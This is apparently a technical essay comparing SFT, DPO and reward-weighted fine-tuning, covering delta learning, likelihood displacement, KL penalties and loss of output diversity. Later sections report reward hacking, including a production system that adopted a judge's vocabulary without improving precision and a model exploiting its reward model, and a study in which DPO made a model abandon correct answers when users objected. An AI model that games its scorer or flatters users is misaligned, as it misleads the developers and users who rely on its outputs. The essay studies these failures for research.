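| DPO on P over Q, at $s = 1$ | 49.8% | 36.7% | 13.5% | 1.36 |
| DPO on P over Q, at $s = 2$ | 76.5% | 20.7% | 2.8% | 1.74 |

SFT and DPO differ more when the model is already better than both samples. If training starts again from the model in the last row, SFT on P would cut its share of acceptable letters from 76.5% back to 29.3%, because P is worse than what the model usually writes. DPO on the same pair would raise that share further, to about 91% at $s = 3$.

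This assumes that the model learns the difference in quality between the letters. But P may also be longer than Q, or more polite, and the model can't determine from the pair which difference mattered to the labeller.

The idea is older than DPO. In 2019, Brown and colleagues introduced T-REX, a method for learning from demonstrations that are all mediocre but ranked. It fits a reward function to the ranking, then uses reinforcement learning to train an agent on that reward. In many Atari games and simulated robot tasks, the agent outperformed the best demonstration in its data, because the learned reward kept increasing for behavior better than that demonstration.

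### Better results from weaker models' answers

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) made the same claim about language models in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They hypothesized that for some natural preference pairs, SFT on the preferred response harms a model or at best doesn't help, while preference training on the pair improves the model beyond the quality of that response.

In one experiment, researchers took UltraFeedback, a public dataset of preference pairs, and removed every response from a model about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger. They then trained the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the remaining pairs. SFT on the preferred responses lowered its average score on eight benchmarks by almost eight points, while DPO on the same pairs raised it slightly.

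A second experiment ruled out the possibility that a few of the preferred responses were better than the model's own. The model itself generated the preferred responses to 50,000 prompts, and a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family generated the rejected ones. As a control, the researchers also trained on these pairs with the labels reversed.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Benchmark average |
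|---|---|
| None | 63.9 |
| SFT on preferred responses from weaker models | 56.1 |
| DPO on the same pairs | 64.5 |
| SFT on its own responses | 62.7 |
| DPO, its own responses over the 3B model's | 64.3 |
| DPO, the 3B model's responses over its own | 63.2 |

The gains of 0.6 and 0.4 are each too small to be convincing alone. The 8.4-point gap between SFT and DPO on the same data and the drop when the labels are reversed are stronger evidence. If DPO helped for some reason unrelated to which sample was labeled better, the reversed labels should have helped too.

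The gains were much larger for a model at an earlier stage of training, the SFT checkpoint of the openly documented Tülu 3. For the original preference data, Tülu 3's developers collected responses to 271,000 prompts from many strong models and had GPT-4o score them, which cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the checkpoint, but took every preferred response from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, without using a judge to score them. The checkpoint's average on eleven benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original preference data. When the preferred responses came from the 1.5B model and the rejected ones from a 0.5B model, the average still rose to 59.3, although the 1.5B model itself averages only 45.8.

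These averages understate the quality of the preferred responses on some tasks. Qwen 2.5 3B scores 63.1 on the MATH benchmark, about twice the checkpoint's 31.2, so the checkpoint's improvement to 42.6 could be ordinary learning from a better model. That explanation fits less well on IFEval, which tests instruction following. The 3B model scores 64.0 there, below the checkpoint's 71.3, yet DPO raised the checkpoint to 78.6.

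The researchers then built 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen models. Results improved as the quality gap within the pairs grew to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. The quality of the preferred response mattered less once it was about as good as the responses of the model being trained. DPO with preferred responses from the 3B model helped more than SFT on responses from the 72B model. However, the checkpoint had already been through SFT on strong responses, which probably left less for further SFT to add.

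Using model size in place of a judge mislabels some pairs, since the smaller model sometimes writes the better answer. The size-based labels matched GPT-4o's on 80.5% of pairs, and relabelling the data with GPT-4o gave a slightly lower average of 62.9. The recipe also worked on OLMo-2-7B-SFT, another open checkpoint, where it reached 55.0, compared with 54.8 for the original preference data.

### A direction with no stopping point

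The clearest experiment in the paper concerns a quality that nobody would want to maximise, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct writes 5.9 on average. Geng and colleagues trained it on answers with fixed numbers of headings:

| Training | Headings in preferred answer | Headings in rejected answer | Headings after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
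| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model towards the number of headings in its target answers. As the hypothesis predicts, DPO taught the model to write more headings from answers that all had fewer than its own. But DPO overshot so far that the trained model turned nearly every word into a heading, although no answer in the data had more than three.

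Fine-tuning on a demonstration with three headings trains the model to write about three. A pair that prefers three headings to two shows only which number is better, and the loss keeps falling as the model moves further toward more headings. This is mostly harmless for correctness, because an answer can't be more than fully correct. But both samples in a pair can have too little length, confidence, politeness or formatting, and training can still push the model to too much. The developer has to limit training, for instance with fewer steps, a lower learning rate or a larger $\beta$, and needs some absolute measure of quality to know when to stop.

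### A proof for a simple classifier

Geng and colleagues analyse logistic regression to explain why two weak teachers can improve a stronger student. Logistic regression classifies a point $x$ by which side of a plane it lies on. Each classifier is a vector in $d$ dimensions, $\theta^*$ is the correct one, and the points follow a standard normal distribution. A classifier's error rate is then its angle to $\theta^*$ divided by 180 degrees. The cosine of this angle is $\alpha_0$ for the student, $\alpha_c$ for the better teacher and $\alpha_r$ for the worse teacher.

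For each point, training raises the log-probability of the better teacher's label and lowers that of the worse teacher's label. When the teachers agree, the two changes cancel. Averaged over all points, the update moves the student in the direction

$$v = \theta_c - \theta_r,$$

where both teacher vectors have length one. The component of $v$ along $\theta^*$ is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$. This is positive whenever the preferred teacher is better, however bad both are.

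The rest of $v$ consists of the teachers' errors, which could make the student worse. Let $u$ and $v_\perp$ be the parts of the student's unit vector and of $v$ that are perpendicular to $\theta^*$. The theorem requires

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\,\langle u, v_\perp\rangle > 0.$$

The first term is the useful signal, which shrinks as the student improves. The second is harmful when the better teacher shares more of the student's mistakes than the worse one does. With many dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, so the second term is usually close to zero for randomly chosen teachers. In an example from Geng and colleagues, the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs can improve the student.

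The theorem also requires training to stop in time. In the same example, if the teachers' errors are exactly perpendicular to the student's and to each other, the student's accuracy peaks at only about 80.2%, and training for twice as long removes the gain. Training indefinitely turns the student towards $v$, whose accuracy is 57%, worse than either teacher. The proof therefore shows that a gap between weak teachers can help, but it guarantees only a tiny gain. Its assumption about random errors is also doubtful for language models, which learn from similar text and often make the same mistakes.

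### When the preferred sample becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall while both samples lose probability. Suppose both start at 10% and $\beta = 0.1$, which gives a loss of 0.693. Doubling the preferred sample's probability and leaving the rejected sample's unchanged reduces the loss to 0.659. Instead halving the preferred sample's probability and cutting the rejected sample's to 0.1% reduces the loss to 0.517.

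Researchers call this fall in the preferred sample's probability *likelihood displacement*, a term from 2024 work by Razin and colleagues. It can't happen if every output has its own logit, since the update then always raises the preferred one. With shared weights, let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small DPO step changes the preferred sample's log-probability in proportion to

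$$\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l \rangle,$$

which is negative when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected sample's is the longer. Pairs of similar texts are therefore the most at risk. Agrawal and colleagues raise this concern about translation, where the two candidates often differ by only a few words.

Displacement isn't always bad. In the example with one adjustable number, when DPO moves $s$ from 2 to 3, P falls from 21% to 9%, and nearly all of the lost probability goes to acceptable letters. If the preferred sample is worse than what the model usually writes, its probability *should* fall, so learning from two weak samples involves some displacement.

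Lowering the probability of the preferred sample is harmful when that sample is good and the probability goes to something worse. Geng and colleagues probably saw this when they paired responses from the 72B Qwen model with responses from the 32B or 14B model. Of the 21 datasets, only these two made the Tülu checkpoint worse. During training, the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected responses fell. Both responses were much better than what the checkpoint could write, so the researchers suspect that DPO was training it to avoid good behaviour.

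A common remedy is to add the SFT loss on the preferred sample, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. Agrawal and colleagues tested this on their translation model, for translation out of English:

| Training | Character overlap with the reference | COMET | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.25 | 84.32 | 1.78 |
| DPO | 49.90 | 84.64 | 1.44 |
| DPO with SFT term | 52.42 | 84.99 | 1.58 |

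MetricX and COMET are both learned measures of translation quality. The added term restored the overlap that DPO had lost and improved the COMET score, but reduced the gain on MetricX. The preferred samples here were top-ranked translations, so staying close to them was reasonable.

The same remedy would defeat the purpose when both samples are weak. In the one-number example at $s = 2$, with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$, the SFT term pulls the model back towards P about 15 times as hard as DPO pushes it forward. Training would settle at 32% acceptable letters, down from 76.5%. A developer therefore has to know whether the preferred samples are better than the model's usual output, which the pairs don't show.

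DPO with an offset, the method of Amini and colleagues, changes the loss in another way:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(y_w) - \hat r_\theta(y_l) - \Delta_r\big), \qquad \Delta_r = \alpha f\big(\text{score}(y_w) - \text{score}(y_l)\big).$$

Here $f$ is an increasing function and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the offset. Two letters then have to end up further apart when one is far better than when it is only slightly better. With an offset of 2, the factor in the gradient starts at 0.88 instead of 0.5. Amini and colleagues compared the two methods by steering GPT-2 towards positive film reviews, using a classifier to score them. Across three dataset sizes, their method produced 66% to 100% of the best trade-offs between reward and distance from the original model.

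The offset adds information about the size of the quality gap between the two samples, which an ordinary preference label leaves out, but it doesn't measure the absolute quality of either one. I also doubt that it helps much with displacement. The loss still depends only on a difference, so both probabilities can fall, and a large offset requires more separation.

### Replications and a dispute

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on mathematical reasoning with Nemotron-8B. SFT on solutions from s1-7B, a weaker reasoning model, made Nemotron-8B worse. DPO with s1-7B's solutions preferred over those from s1-3B improved it about as much as DPO on DeepSeek-R1's solutions with a check of the final answers.

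Another of their results is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. They built pairs from a single model's solutions, with every combination of right and wrong final answers. Nemotron-8B started at about 71.1% on mathematics. Training it to prefer right answers over wrong ones raised this to 73.0%, but the reverse preference also helped, and even the worst combination reached 71.9%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learns mainly from the quality of the reasoning, not the final answer. That may be so, but if opposite labels both help, some of the gain could come from DPO training in general. Reversing the labels on the s1 pairs would have tested this.

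Developers already use such pairs at scale. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes open models trained with a DPO stage between SFT and reinforcement learning. The DPO stage uses preference pairs that contrast reasoning from Qwen3-32B with much worse reasoning from Qwen3-0.6B. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, DPO raised the score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 57.6 to 62.7 and on a programming benchmark from 67.8 to 75.1. But scores fell on two other benchmarks, from 94.4 to 92.4 on MATH and from 77.9 to 75.9 on IFEval. Both drops were larger than the usual variation between runs.

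According to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), DPO on the same data at first left a different model less accurate than its SFT checkpoint. That model is a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. DPO worked after the developers turned off the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly among those parts. A dense model didn't have the problem, so this failure provides little evidence about the pairs.

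Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) challenge this idea most directly in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They took the prompts from an existing preference dataset, in which a judge had ranked responses from many models, and generated new responses with a larger and a smaller model from the same family. On OLMo2-1B-SFT, the model the dataset was made for, the original data raised the average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while new data from five model pairs lowered it by 0.14 points on average. Six other models also improved more with the original data than with response pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, and those pairs made three of the six worse.

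Their explanation is that the model learns to recognise which generator wrote a response. Suppose the larger model uses some feature of style, such as bullet points, in a share $p_c$ of its responses and the smaller one in a share $p_r$. Someone who sees only this feature can pick out the preferred response with accuracy

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{|p_c - p_r|}{2}.$$

With shares of 70% and 30%, that is 70%, and more data from the same two models doesn't reduce it. In the Qwen3 pairs, the larger model's response was longer about 82% of the time. For one pair of models, a simple classifier using only formatting perfectly separated the two sets of answers to school mathematics problems. During DPO, the trained models ranked far more of these pairs correctly than pairs from the original data, but their benchmark scores barely improved.

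Curci and colleagues then drew responses from nine models and ranked the models by benchmark scores, still without a judge. This raised the average gain for three of the four trained models. Gemma2-2B's gain, for example, rose from 0.82 to 2.00 points, but was still below the 3.83 points it gained from judged data. They did not remove the style differences and retrain, so they have only indirect evidence that those differences were the cause. They also did not test the pairing of Qwen 2.5 3B with 1.5B that had worked best for Geng and colleagues. The safest conclusion is that a single pair of models can match judged data, but not reliably.

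A model can also learn a difference that nobody noticed. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions that they answered correctly, then had the user object. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 instruction model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. About half of its DPO data paired responses from Qwen3-32B with responses from Qwen3-0.6B, and Qwen3-32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Training on those pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and training on them with the labels reversed produced a rate of 0.6%.

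The data contained no examples of the behaviour. Only 11 conversations (0.004% of the dataset) involved a user correcting a fact, and in those both responses reasonably complied. Across 15 pairs of models, the log ratio of the two models' rates of the behaviour explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. SFT on the preferred responses produced less than half of DPO's increase, so DPO learned more from the difference here, including more of its unwanted part. Pairs of responses from 23 models, judged by GPT-4.1, also produced less than half of the increase. Blank and colleagues think some increase remained because stronger models tend both to write the preferred responses and to give in more readily.

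## What reward weighting does not fix

Weighting by reward, scoring fresh samples and learning from pairs all depend on accurate scores or labels. Even with perfect scores, maximising the average reward does nothing to keep the model producing a variety of acceptable answers.

### When the scorer likes the wrong letter

Suppose the scorer in the four-letter example is a learned model that scores concrete detail highly. It still gives A1 and A2 a reward of 1 and Q a reward of 0, but it gives P, the letter with the invented date, 1.2 instead of 0.5. Exponential weighting with $\beta = 0.25$ then gives P a weight of 121.5 and each acceptable letter a weight of 54.6, and P ends up at 81%.

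If the same scorer picks the winner of each pair, SFT on the winners also favours P, but less. P now beats both the acceptable letters and Q, so its chance of beating a fresh sample is $0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.8$, and its share after training is $2 \times 0.4 \times 0.8 = 64\%$.

| Training with the wrong score | A1 and A2 together | P | Q | Average by the scorer | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
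| None (reference model) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Winners of pairs | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.97 | 0.52 |
| Exponential, $\beta = 1$ | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Exponential, $\beta = 0.35$ | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.02 | 1.13 | 0.60 |
| Exponential, $\beta = 0.25$ | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 1.16 | 0.59 |
| Exponential, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 1.19 | 0.53 |

As $\beta$ falls, the average score keeps rising, but the average true reward peaks at about 0.60 and then falls towards 0.5, the true reward of P. The models at $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$ are equally good by the true reward, but a developer who saw only the scores would choose the second. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.25 to 0.1 raises the share of bad letters from 82% to 94% here, whereas with correct scores it cut that share from 23.5% to 1.3%.

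Exponential weighting at $\beta = 0.25$ still has a higher true average than SFT on winners, because it almost eliminates Q. This advantage holds only if the scorer's error is moderate. If the scorer gave P a reward of 2, exponential weighting would put 99% on P, for a true average of 0.50. SFT on winners would stay at 0.52, because it uses only the order of the scores.

Fresh samples don't correct this error. With the right scores, P's advantage turned negative once the average reward passed 0.5. With a score of 1.2, P stays above the average and keeps a positive advantage until the model writes nothing else. The acceptable letters get a negative advantage as soon as the average passes 1.

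### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* occurs when optimisation raises a score by exploiting the scorer's mistakes instead of improving performance on the task. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) uses an example with five outputs to compare three ways of optimising a score: changing a model's weights, selecting among its samples and changing its prompt. The example has two scorers, one that overrates two rare outputs and one that overrates the most common output.

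| Output | Base probability | True reward | Scorer that overrates rare outputs | Scorer that overrates a common output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Wahi models training the model's weights as exponential weighting, selection as best of $n$, and prompting as a family of distributions that can shift probability only in one fixed direction and only up to a limit.

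With the scorer that overrates rare outputs, exponential weighting raises the true reward from 0.309 to 0.666 and then lowers it to 0.398 at $\beta = 0.05$. Best of $n$ reaches 0.680 with 8 samples, but with 100 samples its true reward is already below the untrained model's, and it approaches 0.100 as output e is selected more often. The prompting stand-in ends at 0.603 because its limited range keeps it from concentrating on e.

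With the other scorer, weighting and selection lower the true reward from the start. The restricted prompting family also does badly, with a true reward of 0.042 despite a score of 0.870. So a small departure from the original model is safe only if the scorer is accurate on what the model already tends to write.

These results are exact calculations on invented numbers, so they show what can happen but not how often. Wahi also reports a case from a production system in which a judge model checked the reasons given for flagging defects. After a prompt change made the system adopt the judge's preferred vocabulary, the share of reasons that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects didn't change. This case is self-reported and involves prompt optimisation, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is when developers train a model's weights. But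 weight training can fail in the same way. Gao and colleagues measured this in 2023, and in the experiment by Abdolmaleki and colleagues, Gemma 2B began to exploit its reward model partway through training.

### What protection from a bad scorer costs

A KL penalty limits how much a scorer's error can grow in importance. Write $g(\pi)$ for the average score minus the average true reward, and $M$ for the difference between the scorer's largest and smallest errors. Wahi derives the bound

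$$|g(\pi) - g(\pi_{\text{ref}})| \;\le\; M\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

In the four-letter example, the scorer's error is 0.7 for P and zero for the rest, so $M = 0.7$. At $\beta = 0.25$ the KL divergence is 0.53 and the bound is 0.36. The actual change in the gap is 0.29.

The penalty also limits improvement when the scorer is right. With correct scores, raising $\beta$ from 0.25 to 1 lowers the average reward from 0.87 to 0.54. So a developer who doesn't know how good the scorer is can't tell whether a strong penalty is preventing damage or blocking useful improvement.

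Another remedy is to combine several scorers, for instance by taking the lowest score. This solves the problem if a second scorer gives P its proper 0.5, but not if both scorers reward invented details. Wahi points out that a panel of judges can share a preference for length or familiar phrasing. Taking the lowest score also penalises a good letter that just one scorer rates too low.

The more dependable check is an independent measure of quality that is not used in training. For letters, that probably means having people rate samples at intervals and stopping the training when their ratings fall, regardless of the scores. This takes labour, and repeatedly using the same test prompts to decide when to stop gradually makes the check less independent.

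### How an acceptable answer disappears

Even when the scores are right, training on expected reward doesn't restore A1 if it becomes rare by chance, and can speed up its decline. With a separate logit for every letter, the gradient of the expected reward raises each acceptable letter's logit in proportion to that letter's current probability. If A2 has become twice as likely as A1, A2's logit rises twice as fast, and the gap widens. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure to collapse to the objective itself, and argues that a KL penalty opposes this pressure without removing it.

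The KL-regularised optimum derived earlier shows how far the penalty helps. For any two outputs,

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{A1})}{\pi^*(\text{A2})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{A1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{A2})}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(\text{A1}) - r(\text{A2})}{\beta}\right).$$

A1 and A2 have the same reward, so the exponential is 1 and they keep their original ratio at every $\beta$ above zero. But a weak penalty does little to enforce that ratio. The penalty is $\beta \log 2$ higher for a model that writes only A2 than for one that writes each letter half the time. That difference is 0.17 at $\beta = 0.25$, but only 0.0007 at $\beta = 0.001$.

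*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) identifies two further limits in the same formula. First, small differences in reward become large differences in probability when $\beta$ is small. If A2 scores 1.01 and A1 scores 1.00, training raises the odds of A2 relative to A1 by only 4% at $\beta = 0.25$, but by a factor of about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.001$. Second, if the reference model produces one acceptable letter 19 times as often as another, correct training preserves that imbalance.

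Their remedy adds a bonus to the reward of good outputs that the reference model rarely writes. To make the two letters in the last example equally likely, the rarer one needs a bonus of $\beta \log 19$, or 0.74 at $\beta = 0.25$. They report more variety without a loss of quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules. The method still needs a way to judge which outputs are good enough for the bonus, and a rare bad output that is mistakenly judged good gets a large bonus.

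*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing an outcome's reward by its probability, which makes the model produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards. In the four-letter example, A1 and A2 would each get 40%, but P would get 20% even with correct scores. If there were 1,000 different poor letters, each with a reward of 0.5, together they would get more than 99%. This approach therefore suits tasks with few mediocre outcomes.

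### Fine-tuning as Bayesian inference

If one text has the highest reward, plain reward maximisation puts all the probability on it. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this *distribution collapse*. They argue that it comes from treating a language model as a policy for finding the best action, when it is a model of a varied distribution of texts. Collapse can happen even with a good reward and enough exploration, because the best text would still take all the probability from other good texts.

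Khalifa and colleagues (2021) trained a model with a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 for any other. Many ordinary sentences would have earned the full reward, and repeating the word earned nothing extra. The model still converged on a very narrow set of texts that repeated "Paris" as often as possible.

With the KL penalty, the training target is instead the Bayesian update that Mukobi and colleagues described, with the reference model as the prior and $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the evidence. In the correctly scored four-letter example, the prior odds of A1 against Q are 1 to 4. With $\beta = 0.25$, the evidence favours A1 by a factor of 54.6, so the updated odds are about 13.6 to 1. Reinforcement learning brings the model as close to this updated distribution, or posterior, as its parameters allow. Statisticians call this kind of approximation variational inference.

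On this view, deciding what the model should write is a separate task from training it to write that way. A developer who wants a model never to swear can define the target as the original model's distribution with all texts containing swear words removed. Training can approximate that target, but so can sampling from the original model and discarding any texts that contain swear words. If the results are poor, the developer can ask whether the problem lies in the target or in the approximation.

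Korbak and colleagues conclude that KL-penalised training succeeds because it matches a target distribution, not because it maximises reward. Their evidence is that reward maximisation degenerates without a KL penalty, while methods that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning, including SFT, work well.

The mathematics is sound, but newer results weaken that comparison. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Yang (2026) trained a small model on mathematics with almost no penalty ($\beta = 0.001$), and its accuracy still rose by 23 percentage points. This is probably because a solution has to stay coherent to reach the right answer, whereas almost any text can contain "Paris". Reward maximisation therefore seems to do less damage when an output must be usable to earn the reward.

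The Bayesian view also doesn't determine what $\beta$ should be, which Korbak and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. In ordinary statistics the strength of the evidence comes from the data, but here the developer sets it by choosing $\beta$. The view also doesn't protect against a wrong reward. The posterior that puts 81% on the letter with the invented date is calculated correctly, but from a reward that is bad evidence.

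They concede that in translation or summarisation a user may want only the best output. They argue that a full distribution is still useful there, because it shows how uncertain the model is and because comparing several samples can give a better answer than taking the most likely one.

### Early measurements of lost variety

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) compares SFT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the approach that Ziegler and colleagues used. Its experiments used LLaMA-7B, so the results are now mostly of historical interest.

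RLHF gave better outputs than SFT on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts, including news articles for a model trained to summarise Reddit posts. Its lead grew most on the hardest shift, to instructions with several dependent steps. But when each model wrote 16 summaries of the same post, RLHF's were much more alike in wording and on a measure of meaning. A third measure, based on whether the summaries contradicted each other, showed no real difference in diversity, and neither did early tests on instruction following.

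A stronger KL penalty, which should have kept the model closer to the more varied SFT model, reduced both quality and variety. The formula for the optimum predicts the opposite, so the trained models were probably some way from that optimum.

### Pass@1 against pass@k

Recent work mostly measures breadth with pass@$k$. In 2025, Yue and colleagues reported that models trained by reinforcement learning beat their base models with one attempt but fell behind when $k$ was large. Many researchers concluded that reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already find.

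For example, suppose algebra solves 60% of problems, diagrams solve the other 40%, and a model uses each method half the time. If training makes it use algebra 80% of the time, its accuracy on a single attempt rises from 50% to 56%, but the share of problems it solves at least once in ten attempts falls from 99.9% to 95.7%.

In *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, Liu (2026) proves a general version. If each solution strategy is the only one that works on some prompts, any gain in pass@1 lowers the pass rate on at least one prompt. For the base model to overtake the trained model at large $k$, the pass rate must also fall on the hardest prompts. If one strategy is at least as good as every other on all prompts, the model can switch to it without lowering its pass rate on any prompt. Liu's summary that reinforcement learning cannot widen what a model can solve is too strong, because the proof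 assumes a fixed set of strategies with fixed success rates. It therefore leaves out any model that learns a new method or becomes better at an old one.

The measurements are also less clear than the usual plots suggest. Yang tested nine public models under token limits of 3,000 to 16,000. Only one showed a statistically supported gain at small $k$ and loss at large $k$, and only narrowly; none did after correction for multiple tests. A limit on answer length can create or hide such a crossing, because base models write longer answers and reach the limit more often. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model reached it in 30.6% of its answers, compared with 12.2% for the version trained by reinforcement learning.

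Yang then tested four models on 1,060 new competition problems, with a limit of 32,000 tokens:

| Model | Change at 1 attempt | Change at 128 attempts | Supported loss at large $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 points | −2.1 points | Yes |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 points | +0.8 points | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 points | −0.1 points | No |

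For the two smaller models, the loss came from 33 problems that the base model solved at least once and the trained model never solved. On these problems, a single repeated wrong answer made up more than half of the outputs. Most other hard problems became easier, so the damage was limited to a small number of prompts. For example, the base model solved two problems 14 times each in 128 attempts, but after the ProRL training, one had 105 successes and the other had none.

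*What Broke & Why* (2026) draws a firmer conclusion from a three-dollar experiment, in which pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. Solving one fewer problem out of 30 would produce that fall, so it is very weak evidence. Other results point in the opposite direction. For example, the MaxRL experiments and Zhu and colleagues' training on failures alone both improved on the untrained model when many attempts were allowed.

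Pass@$k$ doesn't measure the loss of A1, though, because a model that writes only A2 passes at every $k$. Measuring that loss requires comparing correct outputs with one another. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) does this for a Qwen 2.5 model on six mathematics benchmarks. GRPO lowered all three measures of diversity on every benchmark. On GSM8K, for example, the score for varied wording fell from 0.45 to 0.29. This is better evidence that reinforcement learning narrows the range of acceptable answers, though some of the loss may be in unimportant differences in phrasing.

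### Remedies for lost breadth

The usual KL penalty doesn't reliably prevent the decline in pass@$k$. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) found the decline with and without that penalty, and proposed other measures of distance from the reference model.

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) trains on the best reward among $k$ samples instead of the average. For right-or-wrong rewards, the weight on a prompt with pass rate $p$ becomes $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. With $k = 16$, this is about 14 at a pass rate of 1% and 0.0005 at 50%. Training therefore concentrates on problems the model almost never solves and nearly stops improving those it solves half the time, which is a poor tradeoff for a user who takes only one answer.

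One can also forbid any prompt's pass rate from falling. In Liu's model, this prevents the base model from overtaking the fine-tuned one, but it also removes the whole gain in pass@1 if each strategy has some prompts that only it can solve. A looser floor, which lets pass rates fall slightly, keeps some of the pass@1 gain but only partly protects against overtaking.

### When plain SFT is the better choice

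The case for plain SFT is clearest when good demonstrations are available. If an expert supplies letters like A1 and A2, the targets contain no invented dates, and plain SFT uses no scorer that could rank P above them.

Yang's controlled comparison shows what SFT can achieve with reference solutions. Yang trained one version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on reference solutions to 1,405 problems and four versions with GRPO on a pool of 8,000 problems that included these. Yang then tested all five on 3,000 new problems, with up to 4,096 attempts at each hard one. The GRPO models fell behind the base model after about 200 attempts and ended up solving 10 to 17 fewer problems, although the statistical evidence for a crossing was solid for only one of the four. The SFT model stayed ahead of the base model throughout and ended up solving 24 more problems. It also gave 8.6 different final answers per problem,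 compared with about 4 for GRPO and 18.2 for the base model. These counts are weak evidence of useful variety, because a problem usually has one correct answer and most of the different answers must therefore be wrong.

An unreliable scorer is another reason to prefer SFT, provided the scorer doesn't also select the targets. If it does, its mistakes enter the data, as they did when P reached 64%. A single round limits the effect, but repeated rounds on fresh samples would keep raising P.

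SFT also suits tasks that need varied output. Kirk and colleagues recommend it for writing stories, generating many different attacks to test a model's safety, and drawing many samples and filtering them. The targets have to be varied, because SFT on a narrow source also narrows a model's output.

The case for GRPO over SFT is stronger when a user will take a single answer and a program can check it during training. In Yang's comparison, SFT raised single-attempt accuracy by 12 points, while the best-supported GRPO run raised it by 23.
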